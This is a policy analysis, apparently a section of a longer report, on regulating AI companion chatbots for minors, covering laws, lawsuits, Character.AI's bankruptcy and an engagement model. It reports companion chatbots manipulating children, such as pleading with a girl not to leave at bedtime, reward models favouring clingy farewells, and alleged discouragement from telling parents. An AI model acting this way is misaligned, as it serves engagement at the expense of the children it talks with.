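The government is dealing with late-night use more directly on social media. By default, 16- and 17-year-olds will have no access and receive no notifications between midnight and 6am, although they can change both settings. The government tested three limits on social media with about 300 teenagers aged 13 to 17 for four weeks. Participants generally reported better sleep and concentration, and families found an overnight curfew the most workable. These findings rely on what teenagers and parents said about social media, so they only indirectly support a curfew on companions. In an Ofcom experiment on a mock platform, 95% of participants kept the default safety settings. This suggests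 California's defaults may also stay in place, at least where parents don't have a strong reason to change them.

None of the chatbot measures will take effect immediately. The government planned to put its first regulations before Parliament by the end of 2026, but these concern the ban on social media for under-16s. It promised the remaining regulations within a year of its July response. The Online Safety Act already covers most of the chatbots popular with children and requires them to deal with illegal content and harmful content such as instructions for eating disorders. Some chatbots fall outside the Act because of how they work, but the government has taken powers to apply the rules on illegal content to them.

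Restricting access may move children to other services. A 15-year-old who can't use a well-known chatbot at midnight may find a foreign companion app that ignores British law. Respondents similarly warned the government that age checks on virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, would push children towards riskier providers. The government decided not to impose those checks. It also cites an Internet Matters survey in which 32% of children said they had bypassed age checks, most often with a false birth date or someone else's account.

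No one seems to have measured how many children move to riskier companions when a safer one excludes them. Supporters of the rules can reasonably argue that most children use a few large products, so making those safer would still help many of them. But the children who do move may be those most attached to a companion, who most need protection. To protect them, Ofcom would have to enforce the rules against small apps as well as large ones.

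In England, the Department for Education updated its product safety standards for generative AI in schools in January 2026. Under these standards, suppliers of educational products should not use manipulative techniques, such as flattery, to prolong use. This addresses engagement more directly than a break does, but the standards don't cover companion apps that pupils use at home.

### The EU's ban on exploiting vulnerability

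The EU's AI Act has prohibited some uses of AI since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(b) could apply to a companion if four things are true:

1. The system exploits a vulnerability that people have because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation.
2. Its objective or its effect is to distort their behaviour.
3. The distortion is material, meaning more than trivial.
4. It causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

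Because the ban includes the word "effect", a company can't escape it by showing that nobody intended its companion chatbot to plead. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The harm threshold is much harder to meet. One plea from a companion that makes a girl lose twenty minutes of sleep is unlikely to qualify, but a year of lost sleep and abandoned friendships might, because the Act's preamble recognises that harm can accumulate. A regulator would still need evidence that the companion was likely to cause that harm, and there is little research on children. The high threshold is justified because a ban with such large fines shouldn't apply to every persuasive sentence, but it leaves most everyday manipulation to other laws.

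The planned Digital Fairness Act could fill some of that gap. The European Commission consulted on it in 2025, asking about dark patterns, addictive design and unfair personalisation, and scheduled a proposal in its work programme for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on a text, so companion companies are unlikely to face new duties under the act soon.

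### China's draft rule on letting users leave

China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services in December 2025. The rules would prohibit companies from designing services to replace human contact or make users dependent. Companies would have to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use and get a guardian's consent before a minor could use an emotional companion. They would also have to let users leave easily and without obstruction.

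The rule on leaving would apply to Mia's plea even if the plea used no personal data, claimed no feeling and caused no provable harm. The rule is also easy to test with scripted farewells like those De Freitas and colleagues used. Final rules may differ from the draft.

The draft also shows the risk of giving a government control over conversations. It combined protections for users with limits on politically sensitive content, and a system that detects a lonely child's distress could monitor other things the child says. A country could adopt the rule on goodbyes without adopting the rest of the draft.

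### Bills in the US Congress

Congress hasn't passed a comparable law, and President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, as Levy reports. The bills before Congress differ mainly in how much they leave to parents. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require age checks. The CHATBOT Act, which Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026, seems to rely more on parental controls.

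A third bill, S. 4199 in the U.S. Congress, includes a finding that minors are especially likely to mistake a chatbot for a real person and to turn to it for company. The bill also describes minors as more susceptible to addictive design. Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

ITIF objects to sweeping age limits because it believes parents can make better decisions for their own children. It recommends time limits, content filters and privacy settings that are easy to find. These tools work for children whose parents know about the app, but some parents don't, and a lonely child may be the least likely to tell them. California's approach seems better here because it gives parents control but keeps the protections on if they never get involved.

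### What regulators have enforced

Regulators have mostly used older laws against companion companies. Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop using Italians' data in February 2023, partly because of the risks to children. In 2025, it fined the maker, Luka, €5 million because the company had lacked a valid legal basis for using people's data, an adequate privacy notice and effective age checks. The decision shows that a regulator can punish a company that officially excludes minors but does little to keep them out, though it doesn't establish whether Replika's emotional design was unlawful.

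In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta, OpenAI and Snap, to explain how they earn money from engagement, design characters and measure the effects on children. Davis+Gilbert's *FTC Probes AI Companion Chatbots for Risks to Minors* (2025) notes that the commission was concerned about vulnerable users such as children. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the commission must understand the industry before enforcement, according to the Center for Industry Self-Regulation's *From Protecting Kids Online to Regulating AI Companions*. The inquiry could reveal whether companies train chatbots on children's engagement or purchases, but the commission doesn't seem to have published its findings.

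State attorneys general have moved faster. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, and in June Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. On 14 October, eight more states filed separate suits against OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They argue that the company made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust and then abused that trust (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026).

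These suits rely on consumer protection laws, so the states don't need a statute about companions. But the states must prove that OpenAI deceived people or treated them unfairly, and no court has ruled on their allegations yet. OpenAI responds that it has parental controls, break reminders and a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, which it introduced in August. It also says teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. That figure is some evidence against the idea that most teenagers use it compulsively, but the average could be this low even if a small group used it for hours. OpenAI could publish how much time its heaviest teenage users spend on ChatGPT and how often they return at night.

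## Whether commercial incentives conflict with the child's best interests

The states suing OpenAI and Character.AI accuse those companies of breaking the law. Many critics argue more broadly that the business itself pushes any company selling companions to children toward similar conduct. If they are right, suing one company at a time won't change much, because its competitors have the same incentives.

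A conflict is structural if a company that obeys the law and tries to make money earns more under its revenue model by increasing engagement past the point that is best for the child. One way to check is to imagine that thoughtful people take over the company but keep its revenue model. If they would earn less by stopping at that point, the conflict is structural.

Misconduct is different from a structural conflict between commercial incentives and the child's interests. Meta's staff approved rules that let chatbots talk romantically with children, and Meta deleted those rules without changing how it earns money. A reward model that learns to favour replies that cling to users when they say goodbye, because those replies lengthen chats, is closer to a structural problem, since nobody has to approve the behaviour.

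Commercial incentives conflict only partly with the child's best interests. Companies and children both want characters that remember the plot. Almost every business would also like to sell a child slightly more than is good for her, as a bakery would sell her a third doughnut. The seriousness of the conflict depends on how far the incentive pushes use beyond what is best for the child, and how much a company gives up by resisting it.

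### A small model of the conflict

Let h be the intensity of a companion's hooks, on a scale from 0 to 10. At 0, the companion says a plain goodbye and never sends a notification. At 10, it pleads, teases, counts streaks and messages the child all evening. All the numbers here are invented, and the money is in dollars per child per year:

profit = revenue from use − expected liability − lost trust

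profit = 12h − 0.25h² − 0.75h² = 12h − h²

Each step up the scale brings in $12 more from advertisements and credits. Expected liability is the chance that the company has to pay for harm, multiplied by the amount it would pay. Lost trust covers users who leave because they are annoyed. Both costs grow with the square of h, because strong hooks do disproportionately more damage than mild ones.

The child's welfare follows a similar curve with an earlier peak:

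welfare = 4h − h²

The child's welfare rises at first because children welcome some hooks, such as a cliffhanger or a reminder they asked for. It peaks at h = 2, beyond which more hooks do more harm than good. The company's profit peaks at h = 6, where it earns $36 per child, compared with $20 at h = 2. Stopping at 2 would therefore cost the company $16 per child. Going from 2 to 6 lowers the child's welfare from 4 to −12, which is worse than having no hooks.

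The table changes one thing at a time. In the last three rows, parents pay $5 for each point of welfare they believe their child gets, and this payment replaces the revenue from use.

| Who pays, or what changes | Profit | Company's best h | Child's welfare there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements and credits (starting case) | 12h − h² | 6 | −12 |
| A flat subscription, so that each step earns $6 | 6h − h² | 3 | 3 |
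| Expected liability nine times higher | 12h − 3h² | 2 | 4 |
| Parents who see all of the harm | 20h − 6h² | 1.7 | 3.9 |
| Parents who see half of the harm | 20h − 3.5h² | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Parents who see none of the harm | 20h − h² | 10 | −60 |

If r is the revenue per step and c is the combined cost factor, the company's best point is r ÷ 2c. Lowering it to 2 requires cutting the revenue from hooks by two-thirds, tripling c, or combining smaller changes to both. A subscription that halves the revenue narrows the gap, but lowers the best point only to 3.

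In the parents' rows, the conflict almost disappears when the paying parents see the harm, but it is worse than under advertising when they see only the fun. The conflict therefore depends less on who pays than on what the payer can see.

The model describes one average child. A lonelier girl might reach her best point at h = 1 and bring in $16 per step because she stays longer. The company's best point for her would then rise to h = 8. An app that adapts its replies to each user would therefore push hardest on the most vulnerable child, as the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' simulation learned to do. But the model can't show where real companies are on the scale, because nobody has measured the welfare curve for children.

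### The case for a structural conflict

Claypool argues that the attention economy rewards firms for users' time and personal disclosures. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), which opened the state's case against Character.AI, applies this argument to one company and alleges that its design "prioritizes engagement over child wellbeing". Claypool and the Attorney General are both advocates, so each of their premises needs checking.

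The child is often not the customer. Advertisers pay for views, parents may pay for subscriptions, and investors pay for growth. Character.AI shows how much investors can matter. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, gave the bankruptcy court a sworn account of its finances, which *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) describes in detail. In January 2024, the company took in about $0.6 million a month from subscriptions, and it had no in-app advertising until mid-2025. Yet investors had valued it at $1 billion in 2023, according to *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026). That is about 140 times a year's subscriptions at the January 2024 rate. Investors were presumably paying for the technology and the number of users, long before many of those users paid anything.

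Short A/B tests like those Chai and Meta ran would also miss harms that take time to appear, such as a year of poor sleep or a lost friendship, so the version that causes them can still score best.

Companies can measure use more easily than welfare. The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that Character.AI tracked usage by age group, including declared minors and children under 13. If that is true, the company could have checked how long children under 13 spent on the product, but it could not have learned from the same records whether they were glad to have spent that time.

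### The case against it

Companies reply that manipulation is bad business. OpenAI says that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked, and Character.AI's then chief executive, Karandeep Anand, spoke in October 2025 of building "the safest AI platform on the planet" for entertainment. The farewell experiments support the companies' claim for guilt and restraint, which put adults off the app, but not for the chatbot's promise that it has one more thing to say. Market pressure may therefore remove only the manipulative tactics that users notice.

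ITIF, the think tank that opposes bans, puts more trust in parents. A company that parents believe is safe can charge for that, as car seat makers do. But parents can't inspect an AI companion as easily as a car seat. In March 2025, Character.AI introduced "Parental Insights", which showed parents a teenager's average daily time on the platform, favourite characters and the time spent with each. The Kentucky Attorney General complains that it left out what the characters said, and that a child could stop the reports by changing the email address on the account.

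Not showing parents the conversations is defensible, because a 16-year-old has some claim to privacy. But a parent who learns that their daughter spent forty minutes with the character Mia doesn't learn that Mia begged her to stay for twenty of them. The company could have reported how often a character kept talking after a user said goodbye, which would show parents this pressure without exposing private conversations.

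Defenders also argue that with subscriptions, revenue no longer depends on how much time users spend on the app, and Character.AI's accounts support this more than one might expect. In August 2026, the company earned about $5.3 million, with $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from advertising, and lost $8–9 million, so its costs were roughly $13.3–14.3 million. Rijo reports that computing made up 45% of costs. If that share held in August, computing alone cost $6.0–6.4 million, more than the company's revenue. With about 12 million monthly users, that would be 50 to 54 cents of computing per user, compared with 44 cents of revenue.

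PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) points out that computing costs rise with every conversation. An AI companion company therefore has a reason to want shorter chats from flat-fee subscribers. But these figures are averages, and some of the computing may not depend on how long people chat. Showing several advertisements during an extra hour of chat may also cover the cost of that hour.

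Subscriptions, like advertising, reward companies for users' attachment, because attached users renew. The families' first lawsuits concern a period when Character.AI sold subscriptions and had no in-app advertising. If their allegations are true, a ban on advertising alone would not have prevented what they describe.

The UN Convention makes the child's interests "a primary consideration", so regulators may legally weigh them against a company's. The two sets of interests can still conflict, and permission to balance them doesn't reduce that conflict.

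The case for a conflict depends mainly on the premises that hooks that are bad for children raise a company's earnings, even after losses from reduced trust and liability, and that the people who pay can't see the harm. It depends much less on the premise that the child isn't the payer, since children can pay for products whose hooks harm them. There is decent evidence that some hooks raise adults' engagement at little cost, and that parents see little of what happens in chats, but there is no such evidence on how much welfare children lose. A structural conflict is therefore likely for companions that depend on advertising, credits or growth, and smaller for a flat subscription that an informed parent pays for, but its size is unknown.

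### Character.AI's growth and the families' lawsuits

Character.AI is the best-documented test case because lawsuits and a bankruptcy have revealed figures that private companies normally keep confidential. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas (not the Harvard researcher behind the farewell study), opened the website in September 2022 and released the mobile app in May 2023. Google had held back a similar chatbot. Shazeer said in an interview that a start-up could move faster and that the plan was to "launch as fast as we can". The Kentucky Attorney General treats the remark as proof of disregard for safety, though most start-up founders would say the same about a harmless product.

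According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), which summarises a court notice from the state attorneys general, people had created more than 21.6 million US Character.AI accounts by March 2025, and more than 2.1 million of those, about one in ten, had a declared age under 18. The real share was probably higher, since until late 2025 the company relied on whatever birth date a user typed. The Kentucky complaint mentions characters from *Paw Patrol*, *Bluey* and *Sesame Street*. Users can create characters themselves, so this is better evidence that the app could attract young children than that the company sought them.

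Estimates of the time people spent on the app vary widely. Adams states in a declaration that active users average about 120 minutes a day. If all 12 million monthly users did that every day, they would spend 43 billion minutes a month on the app. That is more than twenty times the 2 billion minutes cited in the Kentucky complaint, which takes its figure from an August 2025 magazine report. The daily average may count only people who opened the app that day.

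Megan Garcia filed *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in a federal court in Florida on 22 October 2024. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had begun using the company's app at 14. Within about two months, his parents noticed he was withdrawn and spent more time alone in his room. The lawsuit alleges that he paid $9.99 a month for the premium version and had sexual conversations with characters from *Game of Thrones*, and that a chatbot encouraged him to engage only with it. He wrote in his journal that he couldn't go a single day without the character, and he was messaging it shortly before he died by suicide.

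Two more families sued in Texas in December 2024, in a case that includes reports of self-harm. In September 2025, the parents of Juliana Peralta, who was 13 when she died, sued in Colorado, and families in Colorado and New York brought cases about sexualised chats. CBS's *60 Minutes* later reported that Juliana had mentioned 55 times that she intended to kill herself, and that the app had not alerted her parents or sought help. In January 2026, Kentucky brought what Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) calls the first case by a state over chatbot harm.

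These are allegations, and they offer evidence both for and against the structural claim. A company that earns $9.99 a month from a boy and then faces a lawsuit over his death stands to lose far more than it earned from him, which suggests that such harm is bad for business. But millions of minors used the app and only a handful of families had sued. As long as lawsuits are that rare, the expected liability per child can stay small even if each case is ruinous.

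In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's case go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's replies as speech protected by the First Amendment. In January 2026, court filings showed that Character.AI, its founders and Google, also a defendant, had agreed to settle Garcia's case before trial, along with those of the families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The filings did not disclose the terms.

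Because the cases settled, no court decided whether the design contributed to the deaths. Other companies still can't estimate what a similar case would cost them, so they can't respond accurately to that liability. The families may nonetheless have had excellent reasons to settle, including being spared a trial.

Character.AI changed its product as the lawsuits arrived. On the day Garcia sued, it announced a pop-up directing users to a suicide prevention line, a revised notice that characters aren't real people, and an alert after an hour's use. Three days after the Texas suit, it announced that minors would see a smaller set of characters. The timing is consistent with liability changing the company's behaviour, but doesn't prove it. The company is unlikely to have designed all these features within days of being sued, so it was probably working on some of them already.

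### The end of open-ended chat for minors

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by late November. It presented the change as a safety measure and promised teenagers videos, stories and streams instead.

The decision counts against the simplest version of the structural argument, in which no company ever gives up young users. But it came after a year of lawsuits and regulatory pressure, so it doesn't show what a company would do without that pressure. The company may also have given up less than it seems, since only about a tenth of its US accounts had a declared age under 18.

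The Kentucky Attorney General also alleges that children could get around the rule and reach open-ended chat by entering a false birth date, and that the replacement feature, Stories, let minors set up explicit and romantic scenes between characters. In December 2025, *60 Minutes* reported that its researchers had logged in with a fake age. The states told the court that the restriction was voluntary and that a buyer could reverse it.

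Nobody seems to have published figures on where the excluded teenagers went, and the company's user totals don't show it. The states' notice cites more than 20 million monthly users and Adams's declaration about 12 million, but the two numbers come from different sources, and Rijo notes that it is unclear from the declaration whether its figure dates from before or after the ban. A drop could also reflect adults who left because they disliked the advertisements.

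### The bankruptcy and the sale of users' chats

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to the court-approved *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it deals with its debts or sells its assets.

The bankruptcy came after the lawsuits and the exclusion of minors, but this doesn't show that either caused it. The company's *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) attributes the bankruptcy to "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", and CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* repeats that explanation. Koebler interprets the court documents to mean that legal costs contributed but that the business was wildly unsustainable even without them. The August figures fit that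 interpretation, with total costs more than two and a half times revenue. Lawsuits and regulators also deterred investors, according to Rijo, so the legal and financial problems probably can't be fully separated.

Revenue grew after the ban on open-ended chat for minors. Monthly advertising income rose from about $0.5 million in July 2025 to $2.5 million in August 2026. So the company could earn more without the users who said they were minors, though nobody knows how much it would have earned with them.

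The company has chosen buyers, but the court hasn't yet approved them. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company says that a firm called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid more than $32 million, in cash and other consideration, for the app, brand and AI models. Disney would pay $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The court has set a hearing for 7 and 8 December 2026.

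Users' chats would go to the buyer with the app. Character.ai denies that it is selling data to a data buyer and says that the transfer lets people keep their accounts, characters and conversations. That would benefit an adult who has spent two years on a story. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part of the bid at $24.7 million and the number of accounts at 21 million. The buyer would therefore pay at most about $1.18 in cash per account, and less if some of the cash is for the brand and the models.

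The company says it won't transfer the accounts or data of under-18s, but that depends on identifying them correctly. According to Bot Mutiny, the states warned the court that the company had probably misclassified many minors' data as adults' between 2022 and 2025. A 14-year-old who typed a false birth year in 2023 may have an account that looks like an adult's, in which case what she confided would go to the buyer with the adults' data. The states also argue that some chats contain so much detail about a person's life that removing the name wouldn't make the chats anonymous.

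The contract itself gave users little protection. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, describes the version the buyer signed on 16 November, before the auction raised the price. That version required a court order that let the chats move without anyone's further consent and freed the buyer from liability for past conversations. Character.AI's promises about consent and age checks were to expire when the sale closed, and the buyer made none about what it would do afterwards. Character.AI now says the buyer is committed to maintaining its safety and privacy standards, and the judge could still add conditions to the order.

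The states have asked for three conditions: age checks that don't rely on a typed birth date, a chance for every user to delete their data before the sale, and a ban on using chats to train models in ways users didn't agree to. The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, asked the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman, as did 39 states and Washington, D.C. The company argued that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer. On 30 October, the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but didn't require one, as *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports.

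This sale is a clearer example of a structural conflict than anything in the lawsuits, because the conflict exists even if no one misbehaves. A bankrupt company is supposed to get the best price for its creditors, and an app is worth more when its users' accounts and histories are included. A child who told a character about her parents' divorce has no say in the sale unless a regulator intervenes on her behalf.

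### Duties of care and loyalty

A remedy for a structural conflict works only if it changes what the company is rewarded for. Replacing a bad manager or filtering one kind of message doesn't do that, but some legal duties can.

A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. If a girl loses twenty minutes of sleep because of Mia's plea, the company probably hasn't breached that duty, because the harm is small and hard to prove. It might have breached it if it knows that hundreds of children chat past midnight on school nights and does nothing. In the model, a duty of care raises the cost of strong hooks, but the company still looks for the most profitable hook strength.

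A duty of loyalty forbids a company from putting its own interests ahead of those of the people who trust it. Lawyers and doctors already owe this duty to their clients and patients, and the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed extending a version of it to online companies that hold people's data. Richards and Hartzog's *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021) would bar companies from designing tools or using data in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. Mia's plea would very likely breach such a duty even if no one could prove harm, because it serves the company at the girl's expense. In the model, this duty caps h at 2.

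*A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (Khan and Pozen, 2019) raises the main objection to a duty of loyalty to users. A company's directors already owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders. If the company earns its money by holding people's attention, loyalty to users would contradict its business, so courts would either read the duty weakly or force the company to change how it earns money. This is a serious problem for a law that doesn't say which duty comes first. For children's companions, though, forcing that change is much of the purpose. A legislature could avoid the ambiguity by stating that the duty to a child comes first and listing what it prohibits, such as training on how long children stay.

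A duty of loyalty also requires someone to judge what is in a child's best interests, and a company will judge in its own favor. The duty would achieve little if the company could make that judgment in private.

### Liability and the problem of an empty bank account

Liability makes the company pay for harm, which in theory brings the level of engagement that is best for the company closer to the level that is best for the child. In the model, expected liability would have to be nine times as high to close the gap. A shortfall that large would arise if, for example, only one in nine harmed children had a family that noticed, sued and won. The true shortfall could be larger, since lost sleep and lost friends rarely lead to a lawsuit.

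Character.AI's bankruptcy shows another limit of lawsuits as a deterrent. A company can't lose more than it has, so the threat of a large judgment means little to a start-up that is already running out of money. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. The signed sale contract makes it worse by requiring a court order that protects the buyer from claims over earlier chats. A family that discovers next year what a character said to its child in 2024 may be unable to collect damages from anyone.

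Legislators could require companion companies to carry insurance. An insurer that expected to pay for harm would have reason to inspect the product and to charge more if it discourages children from leaving. The insurer would need data on harm to set the price, and confidential settlements don't provide it. Fines that don't require proof of individual harm, as in New York's new law, can apply even when families never notice the harm, but a company without money can't pay fines or damages.

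### Measuring welfare in place of time

A company could keep its training loop and change the label. Take the four replies from the earlier worked example, in which the girl says she has to sleep. Suppose that the app asks a sample of children the next morning whether they regret staying up, and trains a model to predict the answer. It could then score replies like this:

score = expected further messages − penalty × chance of regret

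The regret figures are invented.

| Reply | Further messages | Chance of regret | Score, penalty 10 | Score, penalty 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Good night, sleep well." | 0.4 | 0% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| "The story will still be here tomorrow." | 1.0 | 0% | 1.0 | **1.0** |
| "What was the best part of your day?" | 3.0 | 15% | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| "I've been waiting all day to tell you something." | 6.0 | 30% | **3.0** | 0.0 |

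The app lets the child go to bed if the penalty is 20, but if it is 10, the app sends the plea even after measuring her regret and subtracting it. Adopting a welfare metric therefore isn't enough to resolve the conflict, because the outcome still depends on the penalty chosen. A regulator or auditor would need to see that number.

Companies can also easily manipulate measures of regret. A company could ask only on weekends, or have the companion ask in a hurt voice whether the child is sorry they talked. Independent researchers should ask instead, and check the answers against measures that are harder to fake, such as the time of the last message on school nights and the share of goodbyes that the companion accepts. Even then, a child may be glad about every evening but worse off after a year, so the app's weekly numbers can't replace long-term studies.

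Companies already have the tools for this remedy. Meta limited how far its own model could optimize for a faulty score. A company that can protect its engagement figures this way could use similar methods to protect children's sleep if it had an incentive to do so.

### Bans on earning money from minors

In the model, a ban on advertising to children, selling them credits and training on their chats reduces revenue per step to zero. The company's best level of hooks, h, also falls to zero. So does the child's welfare, because the company no longer has a reason to provide even the hooks she likes. It may have no reason to serve her at all.

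In practice, some reward would remain, because a 15-year-old who loves Mia may become a paying customer at 18. If that prospect is worth $3 per step, the company's best point is 1.5, close to the child's. This is one of the better results in the model, but it depends entirely on the $3 figure, which is invented.

The larger weakness of a ban on earning money from children is that it gives companies a reason not to find out which users are children. An unrecognised 14-year-old still sees advertisements and counts as an adult customer. Legislators would have to combine the ban with proper age checks and penalties for wilful ignorance, and accept some loss of privacy for adults. They could also let companies charge parents a flat fee, so that good products could still be funded. The model supports pairing the fee with reports that show parents when a companion has pressed a child to stay, since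 parents who can't see the harm would end up paying for products that cause it.

### Non-profit and public companions

The most thorough change is to remove the owner who profits. A charity, a library service or a public broadcaster could run a story companion that stops at bedtime and sells nothing. Flourish, the wellness app with no manipulative goodbyes, is somewhat encouraging, but it is still under pressure to earn money. Its legal form only lets directors weigh a social purpose against profit.

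Non-profits want large audiences too. A charity that reports "monthly active children" to its funders is still measuring engagement, and a public broadcaster has to justify its budget with the size of its audience. Funders would need to ask for a different measure, such as the regret rate or the number of children who moved from the companion to a club or a counsellor.

Cost may be a smaller obstacle than it appears. Character.AI spent about $1.11 to $1.19 per monthly user in August 2026, or roughly $14 a year. At that rate, a service for a million children would cost about $14 million a year, not counting the extra safety staff it would need. Many of Character.AI's users may have used it only briefly, so a service that children used regularly would cost more.

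Parents may be less comfortable with a state-run companion holding the records, because it would collect what children say about their families, their health and perhaps their immigration status, and a later government could want to read it. An independent body that deletes chats by default would be safer, and it would have no chats to sell if it went bankrupt. The hardest part would be getting children to choose it, because it would compete with companions that are trained to be more tempting.
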